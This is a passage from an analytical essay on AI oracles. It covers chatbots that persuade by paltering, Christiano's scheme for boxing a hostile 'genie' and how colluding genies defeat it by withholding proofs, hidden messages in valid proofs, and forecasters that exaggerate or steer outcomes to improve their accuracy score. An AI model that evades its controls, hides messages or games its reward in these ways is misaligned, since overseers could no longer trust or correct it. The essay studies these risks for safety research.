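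Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did impose such a rule in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When the model was free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. In a further experiment with 818 participants, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points. Under the same instruction, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 11 points, about as much as before.

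Part of the drop came from refusals. The truth-constrained model didn't promote the theory in 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could lie. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of its claims false, but the most accurate quarter of these conversations still raised belief by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

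Corrections may be less useful against paltering, because a careful palterer makes no false claims to rebut. After the experiments in which the model could lie, a second conversation rebutted its false claims and lowered belief to below its starting level.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that telling a Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. This is only weak evidence that lies add little to a chatbot's persuasive power, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points.

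Warnings, the practical counterpart of Milgrom's scepticism, have produced mixed results. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. The chatbot moved them 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI, which almost everyone already knew. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its assigned position and the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The experiment did not distinguish true claims from false ones. By contrast, an abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports that warning people about a biased writing assistant, before or after they used it, did not reduce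 its effect on their attitudes.

A general warning of bias gives readers less useful information than the actual instructions, which may explain part of the difference. If an oracle picked up goals in training, there may be no such instructions to show.

### An oracle that knows far more than its reader

In the experiment with urns, the best-informed senders had 50 draws and could show one or three of them. An advanced oracle might have millions of relevant facts to choose from and state ten. It could then nearly always find ten true facts to support whichever conclusion it is promoting, and a trusting reader would accept that conclusion. A fully sceptical reader who cannot rule out selection will barely change her beliefs, which protects her from being misled but makes the oracle useless to her. Most people in these experiments fell between the two, so the oracle would partly mislead them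 and also teach them less than it could.

The experiments don't show that an oracle would want to steer anyone. The researchers assigned their persuaders a side or paid them to favor one, and the summaries of history and product reviews influenced readers without any known intent to do so. Shifts of a few points after one short conversation also don't establish a limit on what a more capable system could achieve over years.

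Part of the oracle's advantage depends on how people ask the question. Farina and colleagues find, in theory, that a rational receiver always benefits when the sender can show more evidence, although human attention soon limits how much people can use. Requiring evidence on points chosen in advance gives the oracle less to select from, but it can also discard useful information. If someone other than the oracle can list the ten facts, the investor has two better options. She can have a random device pick which three the oracle reports, and then she would be right to move to 77% if all three are favourable. Or she can ask how many of the ten are favourable, which has only one valid answer. For most open-ended questions nobody has such a list, and an oracle asked to write one would again be choosing which facts to include.

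## Choosing among valid proofs and solutions

A valid proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, so its reader does not have to wonder what the oracle left out, unlike an investor who reads three true facts about a project. But the oracle still chooses which valid proof people read.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to take this choice away even from a system hostile to its users. He later concluded that the scheme does not work.

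### A genie behind a filter

Christiano imagines a genie that is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter, which the bottle's owner programs as she likes. She can destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. The genie wants to be released more than it wants anything else, including the end of civilisation. The owner can also conjure new genies at will. In a less fanciful version, the genie is an AI that wants somebody to press its reward button before anyone presses its punishment button.

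The owner asks only for things that a program can check. Christiano's main example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Another is a physical theory that accounts for a large body of unexplained data.

Suppose the filter passes any valid proof and blocks everything else, and the owner releases the genie once a proof gets through. Every proof she reads will be correct, but the genie can search the valid proofs for one that also encodes a threat, or a message that tricks her into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move might also be a destructive AI.

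In Christiano's remedy, the filter runs the checker but withholds the proof, reporting only whether the genie submitted a valid one. The genie therefore cannot get a "yes" without a valid proof. To stop the genie from signalling through its timing, the filter accepts submissions only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends.

The owner can then assemble a proof from many one-bit reports. She asks a new genie each question, then releases it if the report is "yes" and destroys it if the report is "no". She starts by asking for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until a genie succeeds. Next she asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the report is "no", the proof must begin with 1. She continues symbol by symbol until she has the shortest proof the genies can find, or the alphabetically first one if several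 are equally short.

### A four-bit example

Suppose proofs are strings of 0s and 1s, and a theorem has three valid proofs of up to four symbols: 0110, 1011 and 1101. The genies want people to read 1101, which would do its readers some harm. If the filter passed every valid proof, the first genie would simply submit that one. Under Christiano's scheme, honest genies produce these reports:

| Can you find a valid proof ... | Report | What the owner concludes |
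|---|---|---|
| of length 1? | no | it is longer than 1 |
| of length 2? | no | it is longer than 2 |
| of length 3? | no | it is longer than 3 |
| of length 4? | yes | it has four symbols |
| of length 4, beginning with 0? | yes | it begins with 0 |
| beginning with 00? | no | it begins with 01 |
| beginning with 010? | no | it begins with 011 |
| equal to 0110? | yes | it is 0110 |

The genie that answers the fourth question may well submit 1101, but the owner sees only the word "yes". A free choice among three proofs could have carried up to 1.6 bits, but here the rule and the list of valid proofs determine the result, so the genies' preferences don't affect it.

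Christiano describes this as zero influence in a sense that is hard to formalise. One difficulty is that the owner gets the shortest proof the genies can *find*, so the result still depends on their abilities.

The result can also be harmful even if no one chose it to cause harm. If 0110 had been the dangerous proof, the same eight questions would have produced it. Christiano gives the example that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. When the health ministry is choosing between two drugs with different side effects, a fixed rule would stop the oracle from picking the drug, but the rule might still lead to the worse one.

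### Adding constraints until one solution is left

The basic procedure takes about two questions per symbol. A proof of ten million symbols would therefore need twenty million genies and, at ten minutes each, take 380 years. Christiano's faster version needs about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols, which would take a little over 13 hours.

The owner finds the length by binary search. She first asks whether the genies can find a proof of at most half a trillion symbols, then uses each answer to halve the remaining range. Forty questions are enough, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

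There may still be an enormous number N of valid proofs of that length. The owner now adds random constraints, each of which rules out half of all possible strings. After k constraints, about N/2ᵏ valid proofs remain, so roughly one is left when k is close to log₂ N. She doesn't know N, but there are only 2ⁿ strings of n symbols, so k cannot be much larger than n. She uses another 40 questions to find the right number of constraints with a second search by halving.

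In the four-bit example, coin tosses might produce the constraint that the second and third symbols must differ, which rules out 0110. A second constraint might require the third and fourth symbols to match, which rules out 1101 and leaves only 1011. Different tosses could have left 0110 or 1101 instead, so this method gives the owner a random valid proof rather than the alphabetically first one.

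One last genie then submits a proof that meets all the constraints, and the filter passes it on in full. The proof may be a trillion symbols long, far beyond any limit that would make a low-bandwidth oracle safe. Its length does not matter if it is the only message the genie can think of that will get through, since the genie then has nothing to choose. Christiano gave only a rough sketch of the argument, which he thought was probably due to the computer scientist Vijay Vazirani. For instance, the sketch allows two proofs to survive the constraints, but he said that a careful version makes the chance of error negligible.

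### Every degree of freedom except correctness

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, asked why the owner should not simply request the shortest proof in plain English. Another commenter, jimrandomh, replied that the checker already deals with incorrect answers. The danger is correct answers whose other features the genie has optimised against their readers. The procedure prevents this by "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness", in jimrandomh's words. A degree of freedom is anything that can vary while the answer stays valid, such as a proof's length, notation, order of steps or central idea.

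A commenter named Oscar_Cunningham suggested that the genie submit a solution along with a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both but pass on only the solution. This would remove the need to trust anyone's claim that there is no shorter solution. Christiano answered that even a very intelligent genie could probably not produce such a proof. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could show they had found the shortest proof.

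So the owner has to rely on "no" reports that she cannot check. A "no" only means that the filter received no valid proof, so the genie may have found one and withheld it. If the strings were four symbols long, she could test all 16 herself. At 100 symbols there are about 10³⁰ strings, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need 40 trillion years.

As the commenter apophenia pointed out, this lets the genies choose some of the bits again. In the example, they can steer the owner to 1101 with two false "no" answers. The genie asked for a proof beginning with 0 withholds 0110, so the owner concludes that the first symbol is 1. The next genie, asked for a proof beginning with 10, withholds 1011. The remaining genies can answer honestly, and the owner ends up with a proof that is valid but harmful, with nothing suspicious in the reports.

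### Whether the genies would lie

Christiano's defence is that a genie would be worse off if it lied. If it can't find a proof, nothing it does will produce a "yes". If it finds a proof and withholds it, it gives up its own release and gets nothing it values as much in return. Honesty is therefore its best option whatever the other genies do. On this argument it doesn't matter whether the genies can communicate, and Christiano said he could let them coordinate freely.

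Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that genies might cooperate without any contact. Each could recognise that the others are in a similar position and reason similarly, then settle on a plan that all of them would find obvious. Under the "timeless" decision theory that Yudkowsky had in mind, a genie treats its choice as the output of reasoning that the others share, so it decides for all of them, whereas under ordinary reasoning it would treat the others' decisions as fixed and ask only what its own answer will change. The commenter jsteinhardt suggested that the genies could converge on the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message.

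The genies wouldn't need the same goals to cooperate. The commenter nshepperd proposed that if one wants paperclips and another wants staples, they could all work towards releasing an AI that makes some of each. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if the genies valued their share of what the AI made more than their own release. But he replied that one could choose goals that avoid this problem, such as producing the first paperclip as soon as possible, or caring only about what happens before some fixed time. Jimrandomh defended the logic of the proposal but doubted that real systems would meet its assumptions. For example, a genie that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment.

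Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a subtler problem about two years later. Genies might commit to cooperating before they know which of them will have to make a sacrifice. To see why this matters in the four-bit example, let R be the value a genie puts on being released rather than destroyed, and B the value it puts on people reading 1101. A genie that already has a proof loses R by withholding it, so it will not withhold it if R is greater than B.

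Now suppose the genies choose a policy before any of them knows which of the eight questions it will get. If all are honest, three of the eight are released. If they follow the plan for 1101, two are. The plan lowers each genie's chance of release from 3/8 to 2/8, so it is worthwhile whenever B is greater than R/8. The owner's leverage is one eighth of what it was. A genie that would not trade even the slightest chance of release for any B would still refuse in this example, but the owner would need to be sure she had built that kind of genie.

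Christiano came to agree with his critics. In an edit to the post, he compared his argument to the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box, which holds a thousand dollars, untouched. Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains, yet people who take both usually find the closed box empty. The case for the genies' honesty has the same form, since each genie does better by being honest whatever the others do. Christiano rejected that reasoning in Newcomb's problem, so he could not take it for granted here. He also could not rule out a genie that passes up its reward because it thinks it may be in a simulation. In a further edit, he wrote that the scheme does not work at all, and in his reply to Wei Dai he added that he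 had not specified the problem precisely enough.

Nobody in the discussion showed that a real system would coordinate in this way, but an owner facing a hostile superintelligence needs proof that it wouldn't, and the participants showed that nobody can provide it. The worry also fits current AI systems quite well, because "fresh genies" would probably be copies of one trained model, which would reason much more alike than two people do.

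Jsteinhardt proposed either giving the genies conflicting goals or asking only questions with unique answers. The second fix works, but it doesn't help with questions that have several valid answers.

### The Riemann hypothesis, sixteen years later

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he announced it in a four-page note on his website and credited Claude with the crucial steps. He did not publish a conventional paper. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a computer to check.

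A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. As in Christiano's bottle, a program checked the proof and people learned the verdict, so nobody had to read 17 million lines.

In 2010 several commenters doubted that anyone could build a filter that a superintelligent genie could not exploit. One argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a filter. Christiano and others replied that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, but checking a finished proof is a simple mechanical task. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs.

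Even simple programs can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that powerful AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner calls this concern theoretical and had not seen any AI agent attempt such an exploit unless told to. His response was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

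The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof with con-leche, Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by other people in different programming languages. They ran these checkers on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Claude had not added an assumption of its own.

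### Who writes the statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may not be the statement people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but it would reject any attempted proof. A different mistake could make the formal version of a famous conjecture trivially true, and a valid proof of that version would be worthless.

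People had settled the wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on a formal statement of it for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement carefully. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, so Claude had no say in what counted as a proof of the hypothesis.

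This is not true of every AI-written proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the hardest cases. When an AI system writes both the proof and the definitions, it has some control over the correctness test as well as the answer.

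### What the checker leaves open

A system can choose among a vast number of valid proofs of the same statement. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as writing that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He thinks much of it may be unnecessary and the argument might become much simpler. If only one line in a thousand could be independently kept or deleted without affecting validity, the choice of which to keep could carry up to 17,000 bits, or about 3,600 letters. Nothing suggests that Claude hid a message there, but Lean would accept the proof with or without one.

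People can easily remove some of this freedom. A trusted program could delete unused lines, rename everything by a fixed rule and put the steps in a standard order, and the checkers could then confirm that the result is still a proof. This would destroy most messages hidden in padding or names. Unlike Christiano's scheme, it wouldn't depend on the author's goals or on whether its copies cooperate. But the author would still choose the proof's central idea.

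That idea matters most to mathematicians. In 2010, a commenter asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be good for, given that people can just assume it. Another commenter pointed to Andrew Wiles's proof, which also brought major progress on the modularity conjecture. A different proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have taught mathematicians something else.

The Riemann hypothesis may soon have a second proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If both proofs hold up, which one people study first could influence which parts of mathematics they develop next. Christiano's procedure would take that choice away from the AI and make it by length and alphabetical order. These have little to do with how much a reader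 learns, and the shortest proof might well be one that nobody can follow.

For now, few people are likely to read the code. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Fields medalist James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge drew his account of Claude's parts of the argument from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Lean does not check summaries. A reader who relies on one knows that the theorem is true, but has to trust the AI about why it is true and which ideas behind it are important.

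## Choosing among predictions that make themselves true

A choice among self-fulfilling predictions is also a choice among outcomes, unlike a choice among proofs. In Heitzig's startup example, the founder's chance of success becomes whichever of 10%, 80% or 90% the oracle announces.

A prediction p is self-fulfilling when f(p) = p, where f is the reaction function. On a graph of f, with announcements on the horizontal axis and results on the vertical axis, these predictions are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. For a price or a vote share, f(p) is the resulting value instead of a probability.

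### Whether a published prediction can be correct

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast causes activity that changes the outcome. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a paper on prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon replied with one on election forecasts. Both papers showed that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome is bounded and f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.

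Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument for a single outcome between 0 and 1. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the difference must equal 0 at some p from 0 to 1, which means f(p) = p there.

Suppose a candidate would win 54% of the vote if no forecast were published, but a forecast above 50% makes her supporters complacent and lowers her share by half a point for each point above 50%. If the forecaster publishes 54%, she gets 52% and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 52.7%, she gets 52.7%.

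To find that number, the forecaster has to know how voters will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes how far people will believe the forecast. If the candidate's supporters reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 53.2%. Palacio-Vera concludes that there may be a correct public prediction that no forecaster ever learns. A very capable oracle might well learn it, but knowing f would also let it find every other self-fulfilling prediction.

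When f jumps, there may be no correct prediction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of high Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where predictions tend to defeat themselves.

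A forecaster can still be correct in a weaker sense if it randomises. In the Covid example, it could toss a coin each season and announce either 50% or 51%. Cases would be high in about half the seasons, so the forecasts would match the outcomes on average. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learning algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that pass tests of this kind, even if f is unknown and has many jumps. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. The coin-tossing forecaster always announces about 50%, although anyone who knew how officials respond could tell from the exact number whether cases would be high. The method also needs many similar cases to learn from, which the founder cannot supply.

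### Why there can be several

The 1954 argument shows that the curve meets the diagonal at least once. The curve could also meet it at other points, and Heitzig considers these the real difficulty.

In the founder's case, the curve starts above the diagonal and drops below it at 10%. It must climb back above the diagonal before it can drop below it again at 90%, and it does so at 80%. The 80% prediction is precarious because the curve is steeper than the diagonal there. If the oracle announces slightly more than 80%, the startup's chance rises by more than the announcement did, so correcting the figure to match moves it further from 80%.

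Several predictions can be self-fulfilling only if the announcement strongly influences the result. When the announced chance rises from 10% to 90%, the startup's actual chance also rises by 80 points, an average of one point for each point announced. If each extra point announced always moved the actual chance by less than a point, the curve could meet the diagonal only once.

There is also only one meeting point if f is continuous and people react against the prediction, so that f falls as p rises. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a school that predicts whether students will graduate and uses the prediction to decide who gets extra help. A low prediction then raises the student's chance of graduating.

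Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" if they do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each wants to withdraw if the others will. Multiple self-fulfilling predictions are therefore mainly a danger where people want to do what others do, as investors and depositors often do. A forum post by Rubi and Johannes gives the example of a highly trusted oracle. If it predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, while the opposite prediction makes people sell. The post also describes real prediction markets where people bet on whether a named person will find a partner. A low probability may suggest a hidden flaw and put off potential partners.

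Heitzig writes that whichever number the oracle gives the founder, it decides something about her world for reasons that were not in her question. If the oracle's reward depends on accuracy, it may choose the number based on that reward instead.

### What an accuracy reward does with the choice

Under the quadratic rule, the oracle's loss is the squared error of its announcement. If p is self-fulfilling, the startup succeeds with probability p, for a loss of (1 − p)², and fails with probability 1 − p, for a loss of p². The expected loss is

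p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.09 for an announcement of 10%, 0.16 for 80% and 0.09 for 90%. The reward discourages the oracle from announcing 80% but doesn't favor 90% over 10%, although the founder cares a lot which of the two she gets. As with the two drugs that cured the same number of patients, any slight preference from elsewhere would break the tie.

Small changes in the numbers can also change which outcome the reward favours. If the bleak prediction were 8%, its expected loss would be 0.074 and the reward would favour failure, while at 12% the loss would be 0.106 and the reward would favour success. Neither change has much to do with how much better success would be for the founder and her employees.

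Every strictly proper scoring rule favours the extremes in this way. For a rule built from a strictly convex function g, a self-fulfilling prediction p has an expected score of g(p). A strictly convex function is never highest at a point between two others, so Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a self-fulfilling prediction between others can't have the best score. In the founder's case, no such rule gives 80% the best score. This includes the logarithmic rule, which corresponds to the loss that developers commonly use to train language models.

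A designer could break the tie between 10% and 90% on purpose by using a lopsided g, such as eᵖ, which gives higher scores to high probabilities. That would favour the startup's success. But the same oracle would favour a bank's collapse if somebody asked whether the bank will collapse, and its survival if they asked whether it will survive. The designer would have to know, for every question, which outcome is better. As Rubi and Johannes note, this brings back the problem of specifying human values, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

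Their larger worry is that an oracle might make the world more predictable in drastic ways. Life is fairly chaotic, they write, so the most predictable futures may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. The calculation above shows that predictability would count in such a future's favour under an accuracy reward, but not that an oracle could bring one about by announcing a prediction.

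### When exaggeration scores best

So far the oracle has chosen only among self-fulfilling predictions. If it may announce any number, it can often score better with one that is not self-fulfilling.

For any announcement p, the expected loss is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p²

To see how the loss changes as the announcement rises, take the derivative:

L′(p) = f′(p)(1 − 2p) + 2(p − f(p))

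At a self-fulfilling prediction the last term vanishes, leaving f′(p)(1 − 2p). This is zero only if p is exactly 50% or if small changes in the announcement have no effect there. Otherwise the oracle can reduce its loss by moving away from the self-fulfilling prediction. If people follow predictions, so that f′(p) is positive, it gains by moving away from 50%. Setting L′(p) to zero also gives the size of the error at a best report strictly between 0 and 1:

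p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The error is the strength of the oracle's influence times the distance of its report from 50%.

Suppose 60% is the only self-fulfilling prediction, and each point the oracle adds to its announcement moves the true chance by a fixed amount. The best-scoring announcements are:

| Change in the true chance per point announced | Best-scoring announcement | Resulting true chance |
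|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 points | 63% | 61% |
| 0.4 points | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 points | 100% | 80% |
| 0.9 points | 100% | 96% |

If each percentage point added to the forecast raises the startup's chance of success by half a point, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing certain success has an expected loss of only 0.20, even though the startup still fails one time in five. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate but the outcome less uncertain, and the drop in uncertainty lowers the expected loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

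Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in every case. For any such rule, and any prediction p* that gives every outcome some chance, there is a reaction function that makes p* the only self-fulfilling prediction and yet gives some other prediction a higher expected score. Their proof starts from a hypothetical case in which every prediction comes true exactly, and some prediction more extreme than p* scores better. They then shift the result of each prediction slightly towards p*. Now only p* comes true exactly, but if the shift is small enough, the more extreme prediction still scores better.

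They also showed that this is the usual case. If the scoring rule and the reaction function are smooth, and the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1, no self-fulfilling prediction that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is the best-scoring report.

One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces probability p, the true probability becomes

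f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-fulfilling predictions are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09, but announcing that a run is certain makes the true probability 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054. The best low prediction is about 3%, which makes the true probability 8% and has an expected loss of 0.078. An AI that minimised its expected loss would therefore make a run very likely when it could have made one unlikely.

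To estimate how large such errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible outcomes. They found the best report under the quadratic rule in 948 cases and stopped the other 52 runs after two minutes. On average, the best report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities it produced and 0.152 away from the self-fulfilling prediction. The medians were lower, at 0.076 and 0.092. These distances are measured across all five probabilities, so moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of about 0.100. The errors depended at least as much on where the self-fulfilling prediction lay as on how strong the influence was. The simulations show that substantial errors are common in a toy setting, but they can't be used to predict the size of errors in practice, because random linear functions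 needn't resemble the reactions of investors or depositors.

All of this describes an oracle that picks the report with the highest expected score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a trained predictor could come to do this, including by learning to search through possible predictions and compare their scores.

### Repairing the score

For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if there is a known limit on how steeply f can change, a different proper rule can keep the best report as close as desired to the truth. But the incentives under any such rule vary enormously across the scale. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and an AI trained on the rule might predict badly where the incentives were weak. The rule also still strongly favours either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling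 prediction. For three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The expected quadratic score contains a term for the uncertainty of the outcome, and this term rewards the oracle for making the world predictable. Boeken and colleagues propose instead to score an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. If X₁ and X₂ are independent outcomes under the same announcement p, then (X₁ − p)(X₂ − p) is such an estimate, because its average is (f(p) − p)². An oracle that minimised this estimate would have no reason to exaggerate. But its expected loss would be zero at every self-fulfilling prediction, so 10%, 80% and 90% would tie and the oracle would still have to choose among them. The method also needs two outcomes, but there will be only one because the founder launches her startup once.

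Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. In the Covid example, the oracle would predict high case numbers without distancing and low ones with it. Both predictions are correct whatever officials decide, provided the forecast affects cases only through their decision.

However, the oracle may now gain by influencing the decision. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a decision-maker can take one of two actions, the first with a 50% chance of a good result and the second with a 25% chance. If the adviser reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, and the adviser's expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69. If the adviser claims that the first action has only a 20% chance but reports the second honestly, the decision-maker chooses the second, and the expected score rises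 to −0.56. The lie is not discovered because the decision-maker never takes the first action. Hudson's remedy is to make several predictors compete.

### Settling on a stable prediction

In each of these cases, the oracle compares the scores it would get after its announcement changes the world. A forecaster can also reach a self-fulfilling prediction without making that comparison.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought this distinction into machine learning under the name "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the first model's deployment produced. For an oracle that reports probabilities under a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the self-fulfilling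 ones.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same framework to separate learning from steering. Suppose the newspaper's AI correctly announces a 10% chance of a bank run. If it announced a 100% chance instead and depositors did not react, its expected loss would rise from 0.09 to 0.90. Because depositors do react, its expected loss falls to 0.054. The AI has learned nothing new about the bank, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

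Repeated retraining doesn't reward a model for influencing outcomes. Developers deploy a model, collect the outcomes, deploy the model that best fits them, and repeat. They fit each new model as if its predictions couldn't change those outcomes. For a single probability and squared loss, each forecast equals the true chance that the previous forecast produced. Suppose 60% is the only self-fulfilling prediction, and raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true chance by half a point. Starting from 20%, the forecasts go to 40%, 50%, 55% and 57.5%, and approach 60%. In the same case, an oracle that maximised its expected score would announce 100%.

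Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is well-behaved enough and the model's influence is not too strong. In the single-probability case, a one-point change in the prediction must change the actual probability by less than one point. That condition also guarantees that there is only one self-fulfilling prediction, so the theorem doesn't cover the founder's question.

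When several predictions would make themselves true, where the forecasts settle depends on where they start. In the bank example, retraining from 50% gives 48%, then 45%, then 41%, and ends at 10%. Retraining from 70% ends at 90%. The procedure never selects the calm outcome or the bank run for its effects, which removes the motive that the accuracy reward created. But this doesn't protect the bank's depositors if the process happens to start at 70%, and whoever sets the first forecast can decide which outcome they get. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar property in prediction markets, where the equilibrium prediction is close to a self-fulfilling one if each trader has little weight in the market.

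A stable prediction can even have the worst expected score. Suppose 50% is the only self-fulfilling prediction, and raising or lowering the announced chance by one point moves the true chance by 0.9 points in the same direction. The honest forecast of 50% then has an expected loss of 0.25, the highest of any announcement, while announcing 0% or 100% has an expected loss of only 0.05. Perdomo (2025) treats a similar result as a reason to doubt whether matching outcomes is a good enough goal for prediction. Someone consulting an oracle also has reason to doubt the score. The founder would learn her true chance from the 50% forecast, but an oracle could get a better score by announcing 0%, which would lower her chance to 5%.

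### AI forecasts that people act on

An oracle can steer events this way only if people act on its predictions, and they now have better reasons to. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters.

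Companies already sell such forecasts to people who can move the outcomes. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen says that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. Another company, Mantic, forecasts regulation for a large American firm and has worked for the British government. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks its forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because customers use them in trading decisions, but offers no measurement.

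No one seems to have measured a case of an AI forecast changing the public event it predicted. An essay from February 2026 shows how fast a published scenario can move markets, but it was written about AI by people at Citrini Research, a small firm. It looked back from an imagined 2028 in which AI had caused mass unemployment and a stock market crash. *It's 2028. AI Has Made You Much Happier* (Brooks, 2026) reports that all the major US share indexes opened sharply lower on the next trading day, and that American Express, which the essay had mentioned, lost nearly 8%. *Technology is rain* (Gouws, 2026) reports that a fund of software shares fell 5% that day and then rose by more than 10% over the following weeks. Investors evidently reacted to the essay, but the sell-off did not sustain itself as a self-fulfilling prediction would. No one can say exactly how much of the fall the essay caused,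 because we can't observe what the market would have done without it.

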